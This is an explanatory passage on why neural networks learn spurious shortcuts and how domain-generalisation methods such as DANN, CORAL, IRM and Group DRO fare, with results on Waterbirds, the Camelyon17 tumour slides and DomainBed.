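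Neither of the first two inputs on its own predicts the label. If the first is +1, the label is still "yes" half the time. A network has to combine the two, whereas it can use the third input directly.

The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The second layer adds up the neurons' outputs, some counting towards "yes" and others towards "no". Four neurons are enough to compute XOR exactly:

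f(x) = ½( |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂| )

Each absolute value takes two neurons. The result is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they are equal.

Training starts from small random weights of size θ and uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At every step it draws a fresh batch of examples and changes the weights a little, at a learning rate η, to reduce the loss on that batch. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the process into three phases, whose lengths are given here up to constant factors:

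1. **Alignment**, about √(log d / d) / η steps. The third input predicts the label by itself, so each neuron's weight on it gets a steady push proportional to ½ − λ. The push is upwards in "yes" neurons and downwards in "no" neurons, and soon all these weights have the matching sign.
2. **Rapid growth**, about log log d / η steps. The weights on the third input grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but the push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d, because it depends on how far a neuron already happens to combine the first two inputs correctly. By the end of this phase, the network's answer equals the third input for almost every example.
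3. **Suppression**, about (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η steps, which is most of the training. The network is now confident and right on most examples, so they produce very little gradient, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

Training uses about as many examples as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR if the third input were random. With the shortcut present, as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority, where the third input agrees with the label, and to 0 on the exceptions. A held-out test would hardly reveal the problem, because exceptions also become rare in this limit.

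The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d. To see why, write ψ for the probability that the network gives to the answer suggested by the third input. During the last phase, the weight on that input grows at a rate proportional to

(1 − λ)(1 − ψ) − λψ = 1 − λ − ψ

The first term is the upward push from majority examples, which weakens as the network's confidence rises. The second is the downward push from the exceptions. Growth stops when 1 − ψ has fallen to λ. The proof requires the weight to keep growing until 1 − ψ is about 1/log d, so λ must be smaller than that. This bound shrinks slowly with dimension, from 0.22 for 100 inputs to 0.07 for a million, but it limits the theorem to shortcuts that are nearly perfect.

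For a constant λ, the evidence is weaker but more encouraging. In simulations with 100 inputs and λ = 0.1, the XOR weights stayed small. At larger values of λ, several neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network could eventually classify both the majority and the exceptions correctly. It retained the shortcut, with some neurons specialising in XOR while others kept responding to the third input.

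LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a single idealised neuron and found that XOR does overtake the shortcut for any constant λ. Until then, its weight grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This falls from 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions to 0.09 when 1% are, so XOR becomes more than four times slower to learn. The calculation drops smaller terms and ignores interactions between neurons, so it plausibly explains the simulations but doesn't prove the result for a whole network.

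Real training also differs from the theorem by reusing examples, which could make matters worse. The simulated network can't memorise the exceptions because it gets new examples at every step, but a network that sees the same 56 waterbirds on land repeatedly can. Once it has memorised them, they no longer help it learn what a waterbird looks like.

### Features that never predicted the label

In all these datasets, the wrong feature helped the network predict the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that networks can also learn features uncorrelated with the label, and that this can cause failures on new data.

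A hypothetical neuron learns to respond to cows and not to sheep. It receives a shape score, +0.6 for cows and −0.6 for sheep, and a brightness score that averages 0.5 for both. Every cow picture that activates the neuron raises its weight on brightness a little, because the picture is bright as well as cow-shaped. Sheep pictures would lower that weight by the same amount, but they don't activate the neuron, and an inactive neuron of this type doesn't change. The weight therefore keeps growing.

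If both weights reach 1, an average cow gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the neuron responds, while an average sheep gives −0.1 and it doesn't. In darker pictures with a brightness score of −0.7, a cow gives 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The neuron no longer responds, although the cow's shape hasn't changed and brightness was never evidence of which animal was in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues call this effect feature contamination. They proved that in a two-layer network with many core and background features, the loss on the training distribution falls almost to zero while the loss on shifted data stays high. A linear network trained the same way doesn't have this problem, because updates from the two classes cancel. The loss on shifted data is so high partly because the proof makes the harsh assumption that every background feature is positive in training and negative in the shifted data.

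Their evidence from deep networks is less direct. They trained student networks to reproduce the internal features of much more robust teachers, including CLIP, using only images from the training distribution. The students did about as well as their teachers on that distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers. They did worse still on wildlife photographs and on a collection of pictures in different artistic styles.

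Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this gap, because a student should inherit the same ones as its teacher. The argument isn't conclusive, because a student learns from its teacher's features only on the training images, so it could learn to predict them from cues that work on those images and fail elsewhere. The students were also trained on a much narrower range of images than the teachers were.

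A Waterbirds result shows that accuracy can drop sharply without any spurious correlation in the task's training data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds against plain grey, which carried no information about the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on similar images and 75.2% on images with natural backgrounds. A network trained with the usual correlation scored a similar 73.8%, so we can't tell from the worst-group score alone whether a network has learned a shortcut or has difficulty with unfamiliar scenery.

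### How the preferred cue depends on the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which feature a network will use. Imagine sending the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. One can send a rule for predicting the labels, which takes L bits, and then the information needed to correct its predictions, which takes b bits per image on average. The total is

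L + N·b

Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network approximates the rule with the smallest total. A simple rule has a low L, which matters most when there are few images. A more accurate rule has a lower b, which matters more as N grows. The complex rule becomes the better choice when N exceeds

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (b_simple − b_complex)

In one of two tests of this idea on coloured digits, colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape always did. Predicting labels from colour then takes 0.81 bits per label to correct the errors, while predicting from shape takes none. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule (an invented figure), shape would become the better choice at about 1,230 images. The trained networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more.

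In the other arrangement, more data eventually made the networks less robust. Shape agreed with the label 85% of the time. Colour alone did not predict the label, because its meaning was reversed in half of the images, but a small watermark at the edge of the image showed which meaning applied. A network that learned all 100 watermark patterns could predict every label, but would fail wherever the watermarks changed. Networks relied most on shape with intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more. The switch came later when there were more patterns to learn.

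The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all versions tested. The main discrepancy was that networks switched gradually, whereas the account predicts a sudden change.

Marty and colleagues measured L by training networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label, and adding up the extra loss the networks incurred before they learned it. A "simple" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. So the account doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape, but it does use separate measurements of each feature to predict correctly how networks behave when trained on both.

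It also clarifies the earlier cases. In Coloured MNIST, colour is easier to learn than shape and leaves fewer bits per label to correct (0.61 compared with 0.81), so no amount of data favours shape. If errors are equally likely in both classes, a shortcut with 5% exceptions leaves 0.29 bits per label and one with 1% exceptions leaves 0.08. The core feature therefore needs about three and a half times as much data to become worthwhile at 1% as at 5%, and it never becomes worthwhile if the shortcut has no exceptions. This matches the direction of both the Waterbirds results and the single-neuron analysis, though nobody has measured L for Waterbirds.

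### Core features that the network learned but hardly used

A network that answers according to the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with grey. A network trained only on images where the background matched the type of bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on birds against grey. A network trained only on birds against grey did slightly better, at 95.5%.

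They then used this knowledge to develop deep feature reweighting. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers have extracted. Deep feature reweighting keeps the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a new layer trained on a small dataset with equally large groups. For Waterbirds, they drew this dataset from the validation images, whose smallest groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set has 532. They trained the last layer ten times on different random subsets and averaged the weights.

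| Dataset and task | Spurious cue | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Sex | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Groups mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 |

These results match those of group-robust training methods, which adjust the whole network. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on data with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set.

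The network may not have learned about birds from Waterbirds, because it started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains dozens of bird species. The Dominoes networks started from random weights, which removes part of this doubt. When 1% or 5% of the training images were exceptions, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. Even without exceptions, when the original network scored 0% in the worst group, a new last layer could still do this if the lower half of the image showed digits or clothing. It failed when the lower half showed cars and trucks. The failure fits the XOR theorem, in which a nearly perfect shortcut prevents the core feature from growing at all, so a new last layer would have nothing to use.

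Later tests found other limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that the method's accuracy on coloured digits dropped substantially when the images within the minority group also changed between training and test. Retraining on a balanced dataset can correct the weight on a known cue, but it doesn't protect against changes missing from that dataset.

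On ImageNet, retraining only the last layer made a network rely more on shape, but much less than training the whole network did. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures whose shape suggests one object and whose surface texture suggests another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. A new last layer, trained on images with misleading textures, raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the useful information about shape was apparently missing from the earlier layers, or present in a form that the last layer's weighted sums couldn't use.

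A network can learn a feature without relying on it. As in Coloured MNIST, the log loss is lower if a network is less confident when the core feature contradicts the shortcut. Networks with enough capacity can therefore learn both, and the evidence suggests that they often do when there are at least a few exceptions to the shortcut. The evidence doesn't show that the last layer is always the only part that needs fixing.

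### From small networks to large ones

The XOR theorem covers two-layer networks with yes/no inputs, one core feature and one shortcut. Marty and colleagues used small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, because their method requires training a new network for every amount of data. The exact growth rates and switching points will not apply to large models, but the order of learning seems to hold at least up to the size of a ResNet-50, which also learned the background first on Waterbirds.

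Networks with broader pretraining do better on Waterbirds. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), Ghosal and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They pretrained it on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.9% with a large convolutional network after similar pretraining, and found no qualitative difference between the two kinds of network. The transformer design is therefore probably not what helped. These comparisons change network size and pretraining together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

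Without such help, the problem persists. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds reaches a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, which falls to 33.4% when every bird in the training set appears against its usual background.

There are two proposed explanations for why pretraining helps, and neither has been proved. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains much of what it needs to describe the core feature, which lowers L and lets the network switch to that feature with less data. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps the background features but represents them more linearly, so that they interfere less with the core ones. The evidence for this conjecture is only preliminary.

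None of these experiments used a model close in size to today's largest ones, so they can't show how often such models still take shortcuts like those in Waterbirds. But the argument about Coloured MNIST doesn't depend on size. A larger or better pretrained network may recognise the digits perfectly, but when trained on those labels, it will still predict them most accurately by following the colour.

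## Tumour slides from five hospitals: methods meant to make models transfer

Kirichenko and colleagues could repair their Waterbirds classifier because they knew that the background was misleading and had images in which it did not predict the label. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually has neither this knowledge nor such images. Researchers have proposed dozens of domain generalisation methods that require neither. These methods train a model on several domains, such as several hospitals, in the hope that it will also work in a new one. In the most careful comparisons, hardly any of them clearly beat ERM, and the features a network had learned in earlier training often made more difference than the method.

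### Three hospitals for training, two held out

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in realistic ways. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains about 450,000 small pictures cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The slides come from patients whose breast cancer may have spread, and the task is to say whether the centre of a picture contains any tumour tissue.

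Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training pictures. A fourth supplies 34,904 pictures for choosing settings, and a fifth supplies the 85,054 test pictures. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth as the test hospital because its pictures looked the most distinctive. Laboratories stain tissue to make the cells visible, and earlier work suggests that pictures from different hospitals differ mainly in their staining.

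Half of the images from each hospital show tumour so, unlike in Zech and colleagues' pooled X-rays, recognising the hospital does not help a network predict the label. If a network fails, it must be for another reason.

Koh and colleagues trained ten networks from scratch with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), changing only the random seed. Mean accuracy was 93.2% on held-out pictures from the training hospitals, but fell to 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The first figure may overstate accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals, because the held-out pictures come from the same 30 slides as the training pictures. Harder pictures do not fully explain the drop at the fifth hospital, since accuracy on nine of its ten slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9% when the other slide was moved into the training set.

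Not every change of source causes a drop this large. Koh and colleagues looked for datasets with large drops and left out several real shifts that reduced performance only slightly, such as some changes of product category or year in online reviews.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The ten networks had the same design and training data, but their accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. The range from one standard deviation below the mean to one above runs from 64% of pictures classified correctly to 77%. All ten networks were tested on the same pictures, so luck in sampling the pictures can't explain the spread.

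*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out in-distribution data. These models may follow different rules, and their scores on that data give no basis for choosing between them. Even if one of them would work in the new domain, training would produce it only by luck.

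D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best rule for the training distribution is the wrong one. Examples of structural conflict are Coloured MNIST and a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. In a structural conflict, two networks trained in the same way should fail in the same way. If the problem is underspecification, their OOD scores should spread out while their ID scores stay close together. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models in vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed, and found signs of underspecification in all four.

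The ten tumour networks also varied in ID accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so some of them were worse overall. Across eight of the ten WILDS datasets, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points OOD and 2.0 points ID, a small difference. Koh and colleagues suggest that training on several domains and using a separate domain to select models may have reduced the OOD variation.

Miller and colleagues' much larger collection of models provides better evidence. Models with equal in-distribution accuracy did not necessarily have similar accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Testing models on slides from a separate hospital didn't help much in choosing between them either. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) found essentially no correlation between a network's accuracy on slides from the fourth hospital and its accuracy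 on slides from the fifth.

Other measurements made during training might help. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. Each training image had a coloured pixel in the corner that always matched the label. On the out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which were the same digits without the pixel, some networks lost accuracy early in training, some late and some not at all.

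Monin then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a lasting gap would open within the next 200 training steps. It used nine quantities from the last 100 steps, including the loss, the network's confidence and the size of its weights. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 58% of the time on another type of network. Monin also needed the clean images to decide which training runs to include, so the method cannot yet be used to choose a model for an unknown hospital.

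### A bound on the error in a new domain

Much of the work on remedies starts from a theorem in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), *A theory of learning from different domains*. Take a source domain S, which has labels, and a target domain T, where the model will be used. Let H be the class of models that training can choose from, and write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a model h on the two domains. Then every h in H satisfies

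ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D(S,T) + λ

D(S,T) measures how much the domains differ with respect to the models in H. Any two of these models may give different predictions at one rate on S and at another rate on T, and D is the largest difference between those rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can reach.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that reaches this lowest total.

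1. When h is wrong on a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on T.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree on T at most D more often than on S.
3. On S they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, where λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). If a model errs on 5% of source examples, and D is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, then it errs on at most 17% of target examples.

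Researchers can estimate D without target labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, but estimating λ requires target labels. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both domains, so a model trained only on the source is unlikely to do well on the target.

The bound is rarely informative for deep networks. Zech and colleagues' network could identify an X-ray's hospital almost without error. For a class of models that can do this, D is close to 1, and the bound permits any target error. The bound has still been influential because it suggests converting the inputs into features that look the same in both domains, which shrinks D, while keeping the source error low.

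### Matching features across domains

The best-known version of this strategy is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which has three parts:

1. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, its features.
2. A label classifier predicts the label from the features, using the labelled images.
3. A domain classifier tries to tell from the same features which domain the image came from.

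Training adjusts the extractor so that the label classifier does well and the domain classifier does badly. If it succeeds fully, the features have the same distribution in every domain. CORAL, a simpler method, penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features.

In domain adaptation, developers have unlabelled images from the target domain and can match its features directly to those of the training data. Domain generalisation is used when they have no such images, so they match the training domains to each other and hope that the new domain will fit too.

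Perfectly matching the source and target feature distributions can still ruin a model's predictions on the target data. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single number as input. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the label is "yes" above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the label is "yes" below 1.5. The rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" is right everywhere, so λ, the lowest combined error a single rule can achieve on source and target, is 0.

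The domains can be matched by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so D is 0. But the correct answer is now "yes" above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier with no source error gets every target example wrong. The matching has raised λ from 0 to 1, and the unlabelled data would not have revealed this increase.

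Another alignment might have worked perfectly. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example in which two solutions reach the best possible value of the training objective but have very different target errors. The matching objective, like that of ordinary training, therefore does not distinguish the solution that transfers from one that doesn't.

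Matching also does harm when class proportions differ between hospitals. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's were positive. If the features had the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier using them would call the same share of X-rays positive at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33%. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this bound that also covers imperfect matching. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when the class proportions differ.

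Zhao and colleagues saw the effect when they used DANN to transfer between three collections of digits with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. Camelyon17 has equal class proportions at every hospital, so this problem doesn't arise there, but the reversal in the numerical example still could.

### Invariant risk minimisation

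Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require features to look the same everywhere. It requires them to have the same relation to the label. Write Φ for the feature extractor, w for the classifier on top of it and R_e for the average loss in training domain e. The objective is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every domain e

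Suppose enlarged cell nuclei indicate tumour equally strongly at every hospital, while a purple tint indicates it strongly at one and weakly at another. The best weight for the tint then differs between hospitals, so no single classifier w is best at all of them unless the representation Φ leaves out the tint. Finding features for which one classifier is best everywhere is hard, so in practice researchers add a penalty that grows as the best linear classifiers for the different domains become less alike.

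With too few training domains, a spurious cue can satisfy IRM's condition. Suppose two tints are linked to the label. In pictures with tumour, they average 1 and 3 at hospital 1, and 3 and 1 at hospital 2. In pictures without tumour, the averages have the opposite sign, and the random scatter is the same everywhere. Neither tint has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does, because it averages 4 with tumour and −4 without at both hospitals. An extractor that outputs the sum alongside the core features therefore meets the condition. The sum also adds information about the label, which lowers the loss, so IRM selects this extractor over one that outputs the core features alone. At a new hospital where the tints average −2 and −2 in pictures with tumour, the sum averages −4, which indicated no tumour at the first two hospitals.

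A third training hospital with averages of 1 and 1 would rule this out, since no weighted sum of the two tints has the same non-zero average at all three. More generally, a weighted sum of k cues has k weights, and each training domain adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. Unless these equations happen to repeat or contradict each other, they have a solution whenever there are no more domains than cues. IRM therefore needs more training domains than there are independent spurious cues, and Camelyon17 has three training hospitals.

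### Group-robust training

Group-robust training, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with that of the worst group:

minimise over the network's weights: max_g R_g

At each step, the algorithm measures the loss in every group, gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and updates the network on the weighted total. On Waterbirds, the 56 images of waterbirds on land therefore get far more weight than their share of the data would give them. On Camelyon17, the groups are the three training hospitals.

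A model's loss on any mixture of the training groups is at most its loss on the worst group. Low loss on the worst group would therefore guarantee low loss at a new hospital if its pictures were a mixture of those from the three training hospitals, but not if it used a stain that none of the three uses.

### Results on the tumour slides

Koh and colleagues trained ten networks with each method. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

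| Tested at | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 91.6 (7.7) | 95.4 (3.6) |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |

All three methods did slightly better than ERM at the fourth hospital and worse at the fifth. With ten seeds each, CORAL's 11-point deficit at the fifth hospital is clearly more than noise, IRM's 6-point deficit is borderline, and Group DRO's 2-point deficit is not distinguishable from zero. Tuning on the fourth hospital selected the weakest available penalty for CORAL and IRM, and even that did not help at the fifth.

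Results on the other WILDS datasets were similar, with one clear exception. On a collection of online comments, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The method was designed for cases like this one, where the groups in the test also appear in the training data.

To find where the error at a new hospital comes from, Galstyan and colleagues split it into parts on Camelyon17. One part is the error that remains even if a new last layer learns from that hospital's own labels. If this part is large, the features don't separate tumour from normal tissue well there. It was the largest part in the networks that did well. As training went on, it became harder to tell from the features which hospital an image came from, even under plain ERM, and the features became less reliable for unseen hospitals. The growing similarity between hospitals clearly didn't prevent this decline,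 though Galstyan and colleagues don't claim that it was the cause.

### DomainBed

Most papers that introduced these methods reported gains over ERM. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that inconsistent experiments partly explained these gains, and built a common test called DomainBed. Its seven image datasets are Coloured MNIST, rotated digits, photographs from four older datasets (VLCS), images from wildlife cameras in different places (Terra Incognita), and three collections that mix photographs with drawings or other styles (PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet). They held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest.

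The comparison covered nine algorithms. Five were ERM, IRM, Group DRO, DANN and CORAL. Two more, MMD and a version of DANN that matches each class separately, also work by matching features. The last two were Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG, which simulates the move to a new domain during training.

Every algorithm has settings to choose, and the choice needs some measure of success. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules:

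- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings that work best on average for the missing domain, and retrains on all of them.
- **Oracle selection** uses labelled images from the test domain. It is not a fair test, but it shows how much better the choice could have been.

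They gave each algorithm 20 random settings per test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. This is the accuracy averaged over the seven datasets:

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
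| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| DANN by class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No algorithm beat ERM by as much as one point under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the best published result on each of the four datasets they checked, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, for example. They credit a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning. Some earlier gains over ERM probably came from comparing new methods with a weak version of it, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the rival methods might also improve with the same changes.

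Coloured MNIST strongly affects these averages. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% on it and ERM 58.5%, but on the other six datasets IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. MMD's lead under the last two rules also disappears without Coloured MNIST. IRM can work on the kind of problem it was designed for, but only if someone chooses its settings using the test domain. With training-domain validation, it scored 51.8% on Coloured MNIST, no better than ERM. Critics have since argued that most such benchmarks don't test spurious correlations.

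### Choosing a model for a domain nobody has seen

In DomainBed, choosing models by validation on the training domains gave better results than leaving a domain out, although most of the 3-point difference for ERM again comes from Coloured MNIST. Koh and colleagues found that a separate validation domain worked as well or better on the WILDS datasets, most of which have many more domains. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) also argue for choosing models on a held-out domain in *Finding lost DG*, and support this with a bound.

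They treat domains as i.i.d. draws from a population of domains, much as Hoeffding's inequality treats examples. With n training domains and m examples in each, a model's expected loss in a new domain is at most its training loss, plus two terms for the complexity of the class of models, plus

3√( ln(2/δ) / 2mn ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The second of these terms doesn't contain m, so extra pictures from the same hospitals can't reduce it. With three hospitals and δ = 0.05 it is 2.35, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,660 hospitals. Real models can do much better than such a bound, but it shows why 300,000 pictures from three hospitals are in one sense a sample of three.

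One of the complexity terms also shrinks only as the number of domains grows. Li and colleagues conclude that a model meant for new domains should be simpler than one meant for the training domains, and their experiments with linear classifiers on fixed features support this. Testing on held-out images from the training domains doesn't show the need for a simpler model, because models that fit those domains closely score well. Testing on a held-out domain is a better guide on average, but a single domain is only one sample. This is consistent with Camelyon17, where results at the fourth hospital did not predict results at the fifth.

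### Gains that come from pretraining

Galstyan and colleagues reduced the error at the fifth hospital far more by using features from a network pretrained without labels on ImageNet photographs. They froze these features and trained only a new last layer on the tumour pictures with ERM. The error fell from 28.7% to 7.7% at the fifth hospital and from 16.4% to 13.8% at the fourth. Adding IRM or Group DRO did not improve the results.

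The hospitals were still easy to tell apart from these features, so a model can transfer without features that match across hospitals. The fifth hospital had also become the easier of the two, although Koh and colleagues had chosen it because it looked the most distinctive. A domain's distance from the training data evidently depends on the features used to measure it. The frozen network had a different design from the one trained from scratch, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

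On DomainBed, pretraining makes the scores harder to interpret. The networks there usually start from ImageNet weights trained with labels, and many of the "unseen" test domains consist of ordinary photographs like ImageNet's. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared training the whole network on the task with training only its last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features intact:

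| Test domain | Last layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |

Learning more from the training domains brought a gain of 31 points on sketches, which ImageNet resembles least, but no benefit on photographs. When Yu and colleagues replaced the weights with ones pretrained without labels, training the whole network did better on Office-Home too, by 57.3% to 43.4%. They regard the original result as leakage of test information, since ImageNet had supplied both similar images and their categories. If so, a method could rank higher by preserving ImageNet features better, without learning more from the training domains.

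That explanation doesn't fit the tumour slides, because photographs of everyday objects contain nothing like them and the pretraining used no labels. Instead, the pretrained features seem to have been more useful in general. The distinction affects which training method should get credit, though it hardly matters to a hospital as long as the model works.

Tuning on the test domain is another source of leakage. Yu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points when each test domain had its own settings, and by less when one model was used for three test domains. These gains are small, but so are the differences between algorithms in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each model on several domains and either starting from weights pretrained without labels or training from scratch. Some algorithms changed rank under these rules.

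Newer methods start from networks pretrained on images and text from the web, and their DomainBed scores are much higher. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) divides DomainBed's test images by how well the pretrained network already matched each image with its class name. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method tested did poorly on the others. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to depend on what the network learned in pretraining.

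Pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on microscope slides, take the same approach for tumours. Users typically keep the pretrained features fixed and train a small classifier on them. Features that reveal the hospital don't necessarily harm the classifier, as Galstyan and colleagues' frozen features illustrate. They can harm it if the hospital also predicts the diagnosis in the training slides. Researchers can't use Camelyon17 to test for this problem because its classes are balanced.

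## Test images on which the better models do worse

On most benchmarks, in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rise together, close to the line that Miller and colleagues described. If shortcuts are common, though, some models should have higher ID accuracy because they rely more on shortcuts, and those models should do worse on OOD data.

One possible reason is that shortcuts rarely do much harm, and another is that average accuracy hides the harm. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 80% of the images from a new source and the wrong answer on the other 20%. Model A is right on 80% of the images where the shortcut works and 40% of those where it fails. Model B uses the shortcut more, and its scores on the two groups are 95% and 25%. Overall, A gets 72% right and B gets 81%, so B looks more robust although it is 15 points worse on the images where the shortcut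 fails. B's overall score would be lower than A's only if those images made up more than half of the test set.

### Inverse trends on the tumour slides

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds, froze their features and retrained only the last layer. They used ten new seeds and ten lengths of training for each network, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy did worse on slides from the unseen hospital.

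The ID scores lay so close together that the decline was hard to see. To spread them out, Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time and added a penalty that grew when two of them responded to the same features. In the resulting 24,000 classifiers, the decline was obvious for some networks. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak, then fell.

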